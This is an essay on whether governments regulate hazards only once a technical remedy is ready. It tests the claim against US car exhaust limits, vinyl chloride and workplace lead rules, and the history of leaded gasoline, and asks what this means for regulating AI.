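# Do Risk Warnings Become Policy Only When a Technical Fix Is Ready? Past Environmental and Arms Cases, and AI

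## The claim and how past cases can test it

Governments respond to scientific warnings at very different speeds. Chemists warned in 1974 that a family of gases used in refrigeration and spray cans could damage the ozone layer, and thirteen years later governments signed a treaty to cut them. The argument over carbon dioxide has gone on far longer. A common explanation is that governments act on a warning only once an affordable technical remedy exists, and until then they study the problem and wait.

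The explanation matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because researchers and company leaders have warned of serious dangers, while the methods for making AI systems safe and testing their safety remain immature. If governments regulate only once a remedy is ready, people who want AI rules should put most of their effort into the remedy. If governments have often regulated first, they do not have to wait for one. The evidence comes from five pollution problems (car exhaust, leaded gasoline, ozone depletion, acid rain and climate change) and two arms treaties.

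### Two versions of the claim

The claim has a strong form and a weaker one, and its defenders often switch between them. In the strong form, governments adopt a policy only once a ready fix exists, which makes the fix a necessary condition. A ready fix is a technical remedy that, when the government decides, already works at commercial scale and at a known, tolerable price. Adopting a policy means passing a binding rule in response to the warning, whether or not the rule later works.

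The weak form of the claim is only that a ready fix makes a rule more likely, brings it sooner, or lets legislators make it stricter. Few people would deny this outright, since obligations that are easy to meet face less resistance than hard ones. But the advice to hold off on rules and build the remedy first is justified only if something close to the strong form is true.

The idea goes back at least to Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) dates his coining of the phrase "technological fix" to 1965. In a recollection quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), Weinberg said he meant technical inventions that could help resolve mainly social problems. He contrasted these with "social engineering", the slow work of persuading or forcing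 many people to behave differently. Weinberg's *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966) gave the intrauterine device as an example, because a woman has to accept it only once, whereas she has to decide to take the pill every day. Similarly, a safer car avoids the need for a campaign to teach everyone to drive carefully.

Weinberg held at most the weak form of the claim. Most of his examples bypass regulation, and he links fixes to policy only in a passing remark that a "crisp and beautiful technological solution" often helps people focus on the problem it solves. He doubted that Americans would have worried so much about running out of energy if they had not had nuclear power to offer as the answer. This is a modest claim about attention. He also granted that technology would never replace social engineering, because putting a fix into effect takes social action.

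The strong form appears mostly in arguments about climate policy since about 2010, usually with ozone as the example. *Tech Will Solve the Climate Crisis Faster Than Laws* (2010), in Mother Jones, argued that the previous 35 years of energy debates would not have happened if low-carbon technologies had been as ready as substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the ozone-damaging gases) were in the 1980s. The communication scholar Matthew Nisbet, whom Grist (2011) quotes and disagrees with, wrote that alternatives "were already available" for earlier environmental problems, and that this let policymakers act without a strong scientific consensus.

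The Breakthrough Institute's *Technology Leads, Regulation Follows* states the claim most bluntly. It is a US think tank's comment on the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's rule for carbon emissions from power stations, and it cites the plan, the US Clean Air Act and the Montreal Protocol (the 1987 ozone treaty) as examples of the pattern. There is real evidence in the plan's case, since the Environmental Protection Agency itself expected the rule to reduce coal power at a rate in line with recent declines. A rule that requires little beyond the existing trend is easier to pass. This supports the weak claim, about how strict a rule can be, but doesn't show whether a stricter rule could have passed without cheap gas and renewables.

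Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist then at the University of Colorado, has argued the case from history at more length and usually with more care. In *The Technological Egg and Regulatory Chicken* (2011), he expected carbon regulation to be "far more possible politically" to the degree that substitutes compete on performance and price. His 2012 essay for Dialogue Earth, *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, describes a "virtuous circle" in which technical advances made modest rules easier to adopt, while the threat of rules helped motivate the search for such advances. Both works make weak forms of the claim. But in the blog post announcing the essay, *The Real Lessons of Ozone Depletion* (2012), Pielke wrote that innovation had "preceded a treaty" and that substitutes for carbon-intensive energy "will pave the way for international action", which a reader could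 fairly take for the strong form.

Pielke was also one of fourteen co-authors of *The Hartwell Paper* (Prins, Galiana and colleagues, 2010), a manifesto from the months after the failed Copenhagen climate conference of 2009. It predicted "little progress" in decarbonising the world economy until low-carbon energy became reliably cheaper. This is a forecast about emissions, not legislation, so it is not the strong claim. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, without a ready fix, and Prins and colleagues judged that fifteen years of that approach had produced no discernible cuts. They also wanted governments to levy a small carbon tax and spend the proceeds on energy research, so that a binding measure would pay for a remedy that did not yet exist. A case can therefore be evidence against the claim as a theory of when rules pass but support it as a theory of when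 rules work, so each case has to be judged on both questions.

### Kingdon's streams

Political science gives a reason to expect some version of the claim to hold. In a 1984 study of the US federal government, John Kingdon set out to explain why some issues lead to new policy while most do not. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes his model, which has three "streams" that run largely independently. In the problem stream, attention shifts abruptly from one issue to another, sometimes after a disaster. In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff and interest groups draft and redraft proposals over years. The politics stream concerns whether officials have the motive and the opportunity to act, which may depend on an election or a shift in the national mood. Major change happens when all three meet in a "window of opportunity", though most windows close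 without such change.

An available solution is one of the conditions because attention moves on faster than anyone can build a workable proposal. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) quotes Kingdon's line that by the time a window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Policymakers also may not keep their attention on a problem unless they know that a solution exists, a second mechanism that is close to Weinberg's remark about energy.

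Kingdon's "solution", however, is a policy proposal, which need not be a technology. In a commentary on climate policy, Pielke names two new options that broke a stalemate: substitutes for CFCs, and tradable permits for acid rain. The permits are a legal and accounting device. A statute that sets a limit and a deadline but leaves industry to find the means is also a complete proposal in Kingdon's sense.

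Technology still matters because of the tests a proposal must pass to be adopted. Kingdon's list includes technical feasibility (will it work if implemented?) and tolerable anticipated costs, as well as acceptability to specialists, the public and elected officials. Legislators must expect a remedy to work at a bearable cost, but they can expect this before anyone sells it. Kingdon's account therefore gives good support to the weak claim but rather little to the strong one.

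The model is more useful as a source of mechanisms to look for than as proof that they operate. One review counted 311 studies that applied it between 2000 and 2014, but Cairney complains that most scholars use it superficially. Cairney and Zahariadis worry that its metaphors are flexible enough to describe almost any policy process, which makes it hard to establish the causal effect of any one stream.

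### What counts as a fix, and when it is ready

Writers on the subject use "fix" to mean at least three things. The first is a substitute that does the same job without the harm, such as a refrigerant that doesn't damage the ozone layer. The second is an abatement method, which cuts the harmful emission while the activity continues. For example, a scrubber removes sulphur from the smoke of a coal-burning power station. The third is a method of measurement or verification, which lets an outsider check whether a party keeps to a rule but doesn't itself remove any harm. Seismometers, for example, can detect an underground nuclear explosion.

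Substitutes and abatement make a rule easier to obey. Verification makes violations easier to catch, so lacking it should matter most where the parties distrust one another, as rival states do. Some rules need no fix because they ban something people can do without. A hazard can also have a ready fix for some uses but not others. According to Pielke's Dialogue Earth essay, US policymakers began with the nonessential uses of CFCs, where substitutes were available, and put off the uses where they were not.

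A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It resembles abatement because people keep the system and try to remove the dangerous behaviour. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, so it counts as measurement in this scheme.

Readiness also comes in degrees. At the lowest level, experts know a remedy in principle and can name the chemical or sketch the device. At the next level, someone has demonstrated it in a laboratory, a prototype or a pilot plant. At the highest level, firms sell it in quantity at a known price. A remedy meets the definition of a ready fix only at the highest level, and only if the price is tolerable.

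Forecasts are a poor guide to a fix's level of readiness. In 1979 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, reported that alternatives were possible in principle but at least twice as expensive and ten years of research away, according to a paraphrase by Edward Parson, a historian of the ozone treaties, writing to Grist. That forecast would put the alternatives at the bottom level, but DuPont had reasons to be pessimistic. Weinberg was too optimistic. In 1966 he had little doubt that huge nuclear plants for desalting seawater would be built on dry coasts within ten to twenty years, but they were not.

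"Tolerable" also has to be defined independently of the outcome. If the only evidence that a price was tolerable is that the government acted, the strong claim becomes true by definition and past cases can't test it. The price has to come from estimates made before the decision and be compared with what the same industry or country was already paying for similar things.

### The four combinations

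With readiness and adoption each reduced to yes or no, any case at a given date falls into one of four cells.

| | Government adopts a rule | Government adopts no rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Fix ready** | Consistent with the strong claim | Refutes sufficiency: a ready fix is not enough |
| **No fix ready** | Refutes necessity: the strong claim is false | Consistent with the strong claim |

The strong claim is that a ready fix is necessary for a rule. Sufficiency is the further idea that a ready fix always brings one. Few people say this outright, but some imply it. Pielke wrote in 2011 that if replacing fossil fuels were as easy as replacing CFCs, the climate issue "would have been solved already". The Mother Jones piece, however, argues that real breakthroughs in cheap clean energy would make regulation unnecessary. If a cheap remedy spreads through the market by itself and the harm ends, the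 lack of a rule is not a failure. Cases in the top right cell therefore count against sufficiency only if the harm continues while the remedy goes unused.

One clear case in the bottom left cell is enough to refute the strong claim. Hart (2018), in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, notes that environmental regulation usually requires businesses to do things that market forces alone would not have led them to do. A rule that only requires what businesses would have done anyway is too weak a counterexample to count as clear, and so is a rule that regulators expected to waive when they wrote it.

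The weak claim needs a different kind of test, because no single case can refute a statement about odds. It says that the share of warnings that lead to a rule is higher where a fix is ready than where none is:

P(rule | fix ready) > P(rule | no fix ready)

The claim also concerns timing and strictness, which a yes-or-no table leaves out. A case can stay in one cell for twenty years and then move to another. Comparing the date of that move with the date the remedy went on sale may be more informative than knowing where the case ended up.

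### Which caused which

Such cases are easy to misread, mainly because the prospect of a rule can itself produce the fix. Economists use the term "induced innovation" for invention prompted by a rule or price that makes the old method more expensive. Suppose a company expects a ban in five years, pays for research, and has a product ready by the time the legislature votes. Someone who looks only at the day of the vote may conclude that the fix led to the rule, when the threat of the rule came first and led to the fix.

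The most extreme form of this pattern is the technology-forcing rule, which requires performance that no available product can deliver. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) gives the Clean Air Act of 1970 as an example. But the Breakthrough Institute lists the same law among cases where technology led, so the sequence of events is open to interpretation.

Causation may run in both directions. The political scientist Karen Litfin, whom Pielke quotes with approval, compared the ozone case to the chicken and the egg, because there could be no substitutes without regulation, but in many people's minds "without the promise of substitutes there could be no regulation". This condition requires only the promise of substitutes, which is much weaker than requiring a product already on sale.

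The best way to avoid the trap is to compare the date when a rule became a serious prospect with the dates when firms started and stopped research, filed patents, and first sold a product, noting the product's price. Research that starts after a credible threat of regulation and lapses when the threat recedes suggests that the prospect of a rule caused it. Patents need particular caution because a patent is evidence that someone had a method, but not of the method's price. Pielke and Parson draw opposite conclusions from the CFC record largely because they disagree about which of these milestones made the substitutes a real option.

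The cases people study are also a biased sample. The ozone treaty is famous because it succeeded. People mostly forget warnings that were followed by neither a remedy nor a rule, and hazards that a better product ended without any law. A collection of celebrated treaties therefore leaves the right-hand column of the table nearly empty, and nobody can estimate the odds in the weak claim from the left-hand column alone. This bias matters less for testing the strong claim, because a counterexample refutes it however the case was chosen. For the weak claim, comparisons within a single hazard help more than a longer list of famous cases. Such comparisons could be between two countries with the same science and the same products on the market, or between uses of one chemical that have a substitute and uses that don't.

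## US car exhaust limits of 1970: a standard set before the technology

On the last day of 1970 the United States adopted limits on car exhaust that no production car could meet. The Clean Air Act Amendments required 1975 models to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the rules had allowed for 1970 models. Nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, had to fall by 90 percent from their 1971 levels by the 1976 model year. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned these percentages into limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile.

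### What Congress knew

Before 1970, federal laws passed in 1965 and 1967 told regulators to set exhaust limits that existing technology could meet. California, which regulated exhaust before the federal government did, at first required a control only after developers had shown that it worked at a reasonable cost. Development of controls in those years was halting, according to *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a ruling on the 1970 limits by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. In 1967 the secretary of health, education and welfare, whose department then set the limits, told senators that the state of the art had "tended to meander along" until some regulation pulled it forward. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls. Their settlement barred them from sharing research on the subject, according to Vinsel's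 *Establishing the State of the Art*.

Members of Congress knew that the technology to meet the standards didn't exist. The court quotes them describing the standards as "drastic medicine" meant to "force the state of the art". MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history from the trade association of emission-control manufacturers, gives the same account. Senator Robert Griffin called the approach a "dangerous game of economic roulette". *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) quotes a warning from Lee Iacocca of Ford and other executives that the 90 percent cut "could prevent continued production of automobiles". But Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* recounts that Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, argued in 1970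 that government had to shape the market because buyers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars.

The law allowed a delay, and it would be a weaker test case if Congress had expected to waive the limits. The EPA could suspend the 1975 limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide for one year, but only if the carmakers had tried in good faith and shown that the technology was unavailable, and if a National Academy of Sciences study supported that conclusion. In theory the agency could shut down companies that failed to meet the limits. The court thought it would "undoubtedly" never do so, and Senator Edmund Muskie, the bill's main sponsor, said he expected Congress to step in first. The threat was therefore weaker than the law's text implied. But the limits were binding, and Congress intended them to be. They applied unless a carmaker proved its case, and the EPA could not postpone them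 beyond 1976.

### The fight over delay

Volvo applied for the one-year suspension on March 13, 1972. International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors had also applied by April 5. After two weeks of hearings, William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused all five applications on May 12.

His evidence was thin. Carmakers and their suppliers had supplied data on 500 test vehicles, of which only one had met both limits, and no car had met them over the 50,000 miles that the law required. The EPA therefore predicted how the cars would perform:

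emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

A factor above 1 means the controls wear out. The National Academy used 2.5. For Ford's cars the EPA used about 0.8, which implies they would get cleaner with age, though it assumed each owner would replace the catalytic converter once. General Motors had barely tested the most promising type of converter, so the EPA took emissions from GM cars without converters and calculated how much a supplier's device, tested mainly on Fords, would reduce them. The Academy had reported in January 1972 that the necessary technology was "not available at this time". It thought the larger companies might still succeed if they could replace converters, average emissions across cars and count on fuel with very little lead.

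The carmakers sued, and in 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA. The court rejected their argument that "available" technology had to exist already when they applied. It ruled that the agency could count on improvements before production began but had to show that its method of prediction was reliable, and found that the agency had not done so.

The judges also disagreed with the EPA about which mistake would be worse. George Allen, an official on the agency's hearing panel, had argued that if the EPA wrongly refused a delay, it could relax the standard later, but if it wrongly granted one, it probably couldn't take it back. The court replied that relaxing the standard late would punish the company that had made the most progress. Ford was ahead of General Motors, and the controls made cars perform worse, so if the EPA gave way at the last moment to save General Motors,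 Ford would be left with a costlier and less attractive car. This is a weakness of technology-forcing rules, because a company that expects its rivals to fail has less reason to meet the standard itself.

Later in 1973 the EPA set interim standards for 1975 models. Ford had already told the agency that it could cut emissions to 1.6 grams of hydrocarbons and 19 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. Those figures were about half of what the 1974 rules allowed, but roughly four times the hydrocarbon limit and six times the carbon monoxide limit Congress had ordered.

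### The catalytic converter

Most carmakers met the interim standards with a catalytic converter, a metal canister in the exhaust pipe. It contains a ceramic honeycomb or a bed of pellets, coated with a thin layer of platinum or a similar metal. Carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons stick briefly to this coating and react with oxygen at a much lower temperature than they would need to burn in air. The reaction produces carbon dioxide and water and does not use up the coating.

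Refiners added lead compounds to gasoline to improve its performance. Some of that lead ruined catalytic converters by settling on the platinum and covering the places where the reactions occur. Converters therefore needed unleaded fuel, which the EPA required fuel sellers to make generally available by July 1974. Durability was a problem even when the fuel contained little lead. In data on Ford's cars that the court cited, converters at 50,000 miles removed between 21 and 53 percent of the hydrocarbons.

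Nitrogen oxides are harder to remove because the converter has to strip oxygen from them while adding oxygen to the other two pollutants. A "three-way" converter can do both, but only if a sensor and electronic controls keep the engine's mixture of air and fuel almost exactly balanced. Carmakers introduced three-way converters widely in 1981.

The law set emission limits but let companies choose how to meet them, and some found alternatives to the catalytic converter. In 1975 Honda introduced its CVCC engine, which met the interim standards without a converter. The engine lit a small pocket of rich fuel mixture, which then ignited a much leaner mixture in the main cylinder and burned it more completely. Chrysler also introduced a lean-burning engine that year.

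### What the missed deadlines cost the argument

The original limits came into force late. In 1977, Congress pushed the dates back and loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides. The dates below come from Lee and colleagues.

| Pollutant | Limit under the 1970 law (grams per mile) | Original model year | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | In force from 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | In force from 1981 |
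| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Loosened to 1.0 from 1981; cut by a further 60 percent, to about 0.4, by 1994 |

A defender of the claim that fixes come first can argue from this table that the statute's deadlines did not bind carmakers, and that the limits they actually had to meet tightened as their technology improved. This is largely right for nitrogen oxides, where the original target took effect eighteen years late, after the technology had matured.

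It is less convincing for the other two pollutants. The interim limits were looser than the law had promised, but they were strict enough to push most carmakers into fitting catalytic converters. According to Lee and colleagues, the companies had at first resisted converters and tried to meet the rules by modifying their engines. The National Academy calculated that the 1974 rules, which could be met without converters, already required cuts of 80 percent in hydrocarbons and 69 percent in carbon monoxide compared with uncontrolled cars. It therefore expected a one-year delay to do little harm, but that reasoning does not extend to a delay of five or six years.

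The case is strong evidence about when governments adopt rules, but weaker evidence about when rules work. Congress passed a binding limit with no technical fix ready, which refutes the strong form of the claim, that warnings become policy only when a fix is ready. But the full limits took effect only once companies could meet them, which was later than the original deadlines.

### Did the rule cause the invention?

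One objection is that the catalytic converter was already being developed. By spring 1972 carmakers and suppliers were testing several kinds, and the court noted that the EPA had based its predictions on "known elements of existing catalytic converter systems". This is presumably why the Breakthrough Institute listed the Clean Air Act among its cases of technology leading regulation.

However, a prototype that almost always fails the test is not a ready fix, and the 1972 test fleets came more than a year after the law, so they were partly a response to it. Congress also doesn't seem to have acted because it had the converter in mind. The court concluded from the legislative history that Congress expected the law to push the industry to study new types of engine as well as new controls, and it remarked that the companies had instead focused narrowly on converters.

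Patents give a rough check on the timing, and they follow the pattern we would expect if the rules drove the research. Lee and colleagues found 2,098 US patents on car emission controls that companies had applied for between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, began to fall in the middle of the decade as Congress and the EPA put off the deadlines, and stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s. They rose again as California passed stricter laws in 1988 and Congress did the same in 1990.

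The study also tested the link statistically, using the cost of emission-control equipment in preceding years to measure how strict the rules were. In 1970–73 and 1990–93, the periods of the two most ambitious laws, higher costs were associated with more patents from both carmakers and their parts suppliers. The total number of car patents did not explain the pattern.

This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. The series starts in 1970, so it can't show how much patenting preceded the law. The later fall could also mean that the engineers had succeeded. Lee and colleagues think the industry may have developed three-way converters by the mid-1970s, though not perfected them. They also assumed that equipment costs stayed constant from 1970 to 1972, which leaves very little variation for estimating an effect in the first of those periods. The rise and fall of patenting over three decades is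 more persuasive than the regression.

Based on the record, I think the law turned an unreliable prototype into a mass-produced part several years sooner than the market would have, if the market would have at all.

### Vinyl chloride, and a case where forcing failed

A faster example is the US workplace limit on vinyl chloride, a gas that chemical companies turn into PVC plastic and that causes liver cancer. In October 1974 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the amount allowed in factory air from 500 parts per million to 1, although its own technical consultant and the industry both considered this infeasible. The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes* records a Hooker Chemical representative saying that the company's plants could not keep operating under the proposed standard, though the proposal then was "no detectable level", which is stricter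 than the final rule. The industry sued and lost in January 1975. The judges focused on the danger to the 6,500 workers and treated feasibility "almost cursorily", according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*.

The plants complied within eighteen months. *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compared the consultant's forecast of about $1 billion with the $228 million to $278 million that companies later said they had spent. Within a year of the rule, a company had commercialised a new "stripping" process that improved PVC production and reduced workers' exposure. OSHA had expected most of the other steps, such as sealing leaks, better ventilation and automation. The methods were therefore closer to ready than the industry had claimed,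 but when OSHA acted, the best available estimate of their cost was about four times the real figure.

In 1978 OSHA also tightened a limit before a technical fix was ready, this time for airborne lead in workplaces, but the rule didn't produce a fix in the smelters that recycle old batteries. OSHA cut the limit from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre, partly in the hope that a new smelting process would spread. The only US smelter of this kind to use the process went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. In early 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment found that lead levels in the industry's plants were still well above the limit, and that companies were relying mainly on respirators and hygiene.

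### How accurate are forecasts of what a rule will cost?

The best-known test of whether regulation costs less than expected produced mixed results, though cases like vinyl chloride have encouraged a belief that it nearly always does. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared official forecasts with later studies of actual costs for 28 rules. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of only 3. But for EPA and OSHA rules, forecasts of unit cost, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were often accurate, and overestimates were about as common as underestimates. Unit costs were consistently lower than forecast only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits.

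The two findings are consistent because many rules removed less pollution than regulators had predicted, sometimes because there was less to remove and sometimes because companies did not comply. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), an earlier working paper with a slightly smaller sample, gives the example of a 1976 rule on coke ovens. Industry spent far less than expected mainly because compliance was incomplete, so low spending in such cases is not evidence that new technology made compliance cheap.

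The working paper also warns that if industry protests, wins a delay and then complies cheaply, its original estimate may look like scaremongering, even though immediate compliance might have cost about as much as industry predicted. This applies to cars because carmakers never had to meet the full limits in 1975. Their success in the 1980s shows that the standard was achievable, but Iacocca may still have been right about the original date.

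The sample is also limited to rules whose outcomes somebody had already studied, and to the forecasts of regulators, not those of the regulated companies. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, consider the earlier evidence that costs come in below forecast "largely suggestive". Their own review covers 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. For nearly 70 percent of the rules, companies complied in substantially different ways from those the agency had anticipated. Regulators are evidently not very good at predicting which technology companies will use, which is an argument for Congress's approach in 1970 of setting the required performance and leaving the method open.

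## Lead in gasoline: why known alternatives did not bring early limits

The lead that ruined catalytic converters had been in American gasoline since 1923. Doctors warned from the start that it might poison the public, and refiners knew other ways to get the same benefit. Yet the federal government didn't limit lead until the 1970s, so a ready fix was not enough to bring about a rule.

### Why refiners chose lead

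Fuel that ignites too early in a cylinder makes an engine "knock", which wastes power and limits how far the engine can compress its fuel. Octane measures how well a fuel resists knock. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, to a gallon of gasoline stopped the knock. The additive cost about a penny per gallon of gasoline, according to *ETHYL*, a history of the additive (Kovarik, 2005). Thomas Midgley, who led the research, calculated in 1923 that it could take a fifth of the gasoline market and earn $36 million a year. GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell it, and DuPont, which owned part of GM, manufactured it.

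The companies described effective alternatives to lead in their own papers but told the public that nothing else would work. In 1922 Midgley wrote that engineers had known "for some time" that alcohol and benzene reduced knocking. Kovarik reports that a blend with 10 to 20 percent ethanol worked as well as lead, and that two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol in fuel. Standard Oil sold a blend with benzol (crude benzene) around Baltimore and Washington. In September 1925 Frank Howard of Standard Oil wrote to Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, that benzol blends were "equal or superior" to leaded gasoline in preventing knock.

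It is less clear that these alternatives could have supplied the whole country. The Ford Motor Company, a competitor of GM, passed on a report that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make. At that price, the alcohol in a gallon of 10 percent blend would have cost one or two cents and replaced a tenth of a gallon of gasoline. That is close to the price of adding lead, but the figure came from an interested party, and nobody had shown that distilleries could make enough alcohol. Kovarik criticises other historians for accepting the industry's view that lead had no practical rival.

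Another, simpler alternative was to keep selling ordinary gasoline, which every car had run on until 1923. A ban on leaded gasoline in 1925 would have slowed the move to more powerful engines, but it would not have stopped anyone from driving.

### The deaths of 1924 and the conference of 1925

In late October 1924, five workers died at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in Bayway, New Jersey, and 35 more had tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. The plant had only 49 workers, according to *A 'Gift of God'?*, Rosner and Markowitz's study of the controversy. Other workers had already died at GM's site in Dayton, Ohio, and at a DuPont plant in New Jersey. New York City, Philadelphia and several states soon banned the sale of leaded gasoline, and New York City's ban lasted more than three years. Some of these governments acted within days, when most pumps already supplied the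 substitute, unleaded gasoline.

The federal government had let the industry pay for the research. In 1922, after a chemistry professor warned of "a serious menace to the public health", an official at the Public Health Service proposed experiments. The head of the division that would have run the experiments objected that they might take a year and suggested relying on the industry's data. GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. By the summer of 1924, the contract required the bureau to submit its papers to Ethyl for "comment, criticism, and approval". The bureau released its reassuring findings the day after the fifth Bayway worker died.

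Scientists outside the industry didn't trust those findings, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington. Howard described tetraethyl lead as an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, thought manufacturers should have to prove such a substance harmless before selling it. Most of the public health officials disagreed and wanted strong evidence of harm before any ban. The conference gave little attention to alternatives. According to a newspaper report that Kovarik quotes, the organisers had planned to hear from inventors of other additives but decided at the last minute that this was outside the conference's scope.

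Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. The committee examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and reported within seven months that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. Its members knew that such a short study could show little, and they warned that years of exposure might cause chronic disease. They urged Congress to pay for further research, but Rosner and Markowitz found that this never happened. Sales resumed, and within a few years nearly all American gasoline contained lead.

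For the next four decades the lead industry paid for most of the research on whether its product was safe. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, ran much of it. He argued that people had always absorbed some lead, that the body got rid of it, and that it did no harm below a threshold of 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults. No federal agency had clear authority to overrule the industry. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) dates such authority to around 1970, when Congress passed the Clean Air Act and the EPA began work.

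The early history of lead is therefore evidence against the idea that a ready fix is sufficient for a rule, though the evidence would be stronger if someone had proved that ethanol could replace lead everywhere. The alternatives did not bring early limits because the officials in charge were not convinced that leaded gasoline was harmful. The industry's behaviour gives some support to the weak claim that a fix makes a rule more likely. Its executives denied in public that substitutes existed while discussing them in private, which suggests they thought that admitting it would help the case for a ban.

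### Two rules in 1973, for two different reasons

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, made the first serious challenge to Kehoe. While measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, he found that lead from everyday surroundings kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. The lead in the human body that Kehoe had considered natural came largely from pollution.

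By 1973 the EPA had issued two rules on lead in gasoline. One required the sale of unleaded fuel to protect catalytic converters, and would have been necessary even if lead were harmless to people. Unleaded fuel could contain no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon, while leaded fuel could contain up to 4 grams. The other rule protected health by limiting the average lead content of all the gasoline a refinery sold, including fuel for older cars. It aimed to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65 percent between 1971 and 1980.

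Opponents said the health rule was unnecessary because lead would disappear as drivers replaced their old cars. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the rule as young EPA employees, recall two answers: old cars would take many years to wear out, and carmakers might find a way to meet the exhaust limits with engines that could still burn leaded fuel. Honda's 1975 engine, which didn't need a catalytic converter, showed that the second worry was reasonable.

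The health rule came close to failing. The Department of Health, Education and Welfare opposed it, and its secretary wrote that there was "no firm evidence" that lead from gasoline harmed the general public. An Arab oil embargo had also caused fuel shortages, and making unleaded gasoline takes more crude oil. The EPA's first proposal relied on an equation linking lead in the air to lead in blood. After critics attacked the equation, the agency shifted its argument to children swallowing lead in dirt and dust near roads. It issued the final rule in December 1973, after the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, won a court order forcing a decision.

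Ethyl sued, and a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit set the rule aside. In March 1976 the full court reversed that decision in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, holding that the Clean Air Act allowed the agency to act as a precaution, without proof of actual harm. The ruling changed the burden of proof that had protected lead in 1925, while the methods of making high-octane fuel without lead had changed much less since then. Industry witnesses had predicted that the rule would endanger as many as 50 refineries, but Bridbord and Hanson know of only one that closed supposedly because of it, a small, old refinery.

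The evidence of harm became much stronger after the rule. The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues collected baby teeth, which preserve a record of past exposure, from 2,500 schoolchildren. Children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance, even after the researchers accounted for differences such as social class. In a national survey from 1976 to 1980, average blood lead fell in step with the amount of lead refiners used. Between that survey and one from 1999 to 2002, the share of children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98 percent. Less lead in food and paint also contributed, but researchers on six continents have found the same close link between blood lead and leaded gasoline.

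Bridbord and Hanson add that nobody could have detected the effects of low exposure earlier, because almost every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood. By lowering exposure, the rule therefore helped produce the evidence that later justified a stricter one.

### Why refiners came to defend the limits

After several delays, the health limits took effect in October 1979. From October 1980, most large refineries could average up to 0.5 grams of lead per gallon across leaded and unleaded gasoline combined. A refinery that made half its gasoline unleaded could therefore put about one gram in each gallon of leaded gasoline. Small refineries had looser limits, up to 2.65 grams per gallon for the smallest.

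In August 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review of these limits, and most people expected the review to weaken them. Instead, the EPA tightened them in October 1982. Loeb, in *Leading the Charge*, attributes this partly to firm public opposition to deregulation and partly to refiners who had changed their minds. Many had opposed limits on lead since the 1920s, but by 1981 some had paid for equipment to make high-octane gasoline without it. If the government dropped the limits, competitors that had spent nothing could go back to cheap lead and undercut them.

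The large refiners also objected to the looser limits for small refineries. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) reports that most of the industry wanted the rules repealed until several large companies saw that they would gain more by keeping the rules and ending these exemptions. New government data on lead's health effects also made repeal harder to defend in 1982.

The administration had still promised relief to businesses, and small refineries could not easily afford new equipment. The EPA resolved this by letting a small refinery keep using more lead than the limit if it paid another refinery to use less. According to Loeb, this trading mattered mainly because it made agreement on a stricter rule possible, and the money it saved was secondary.

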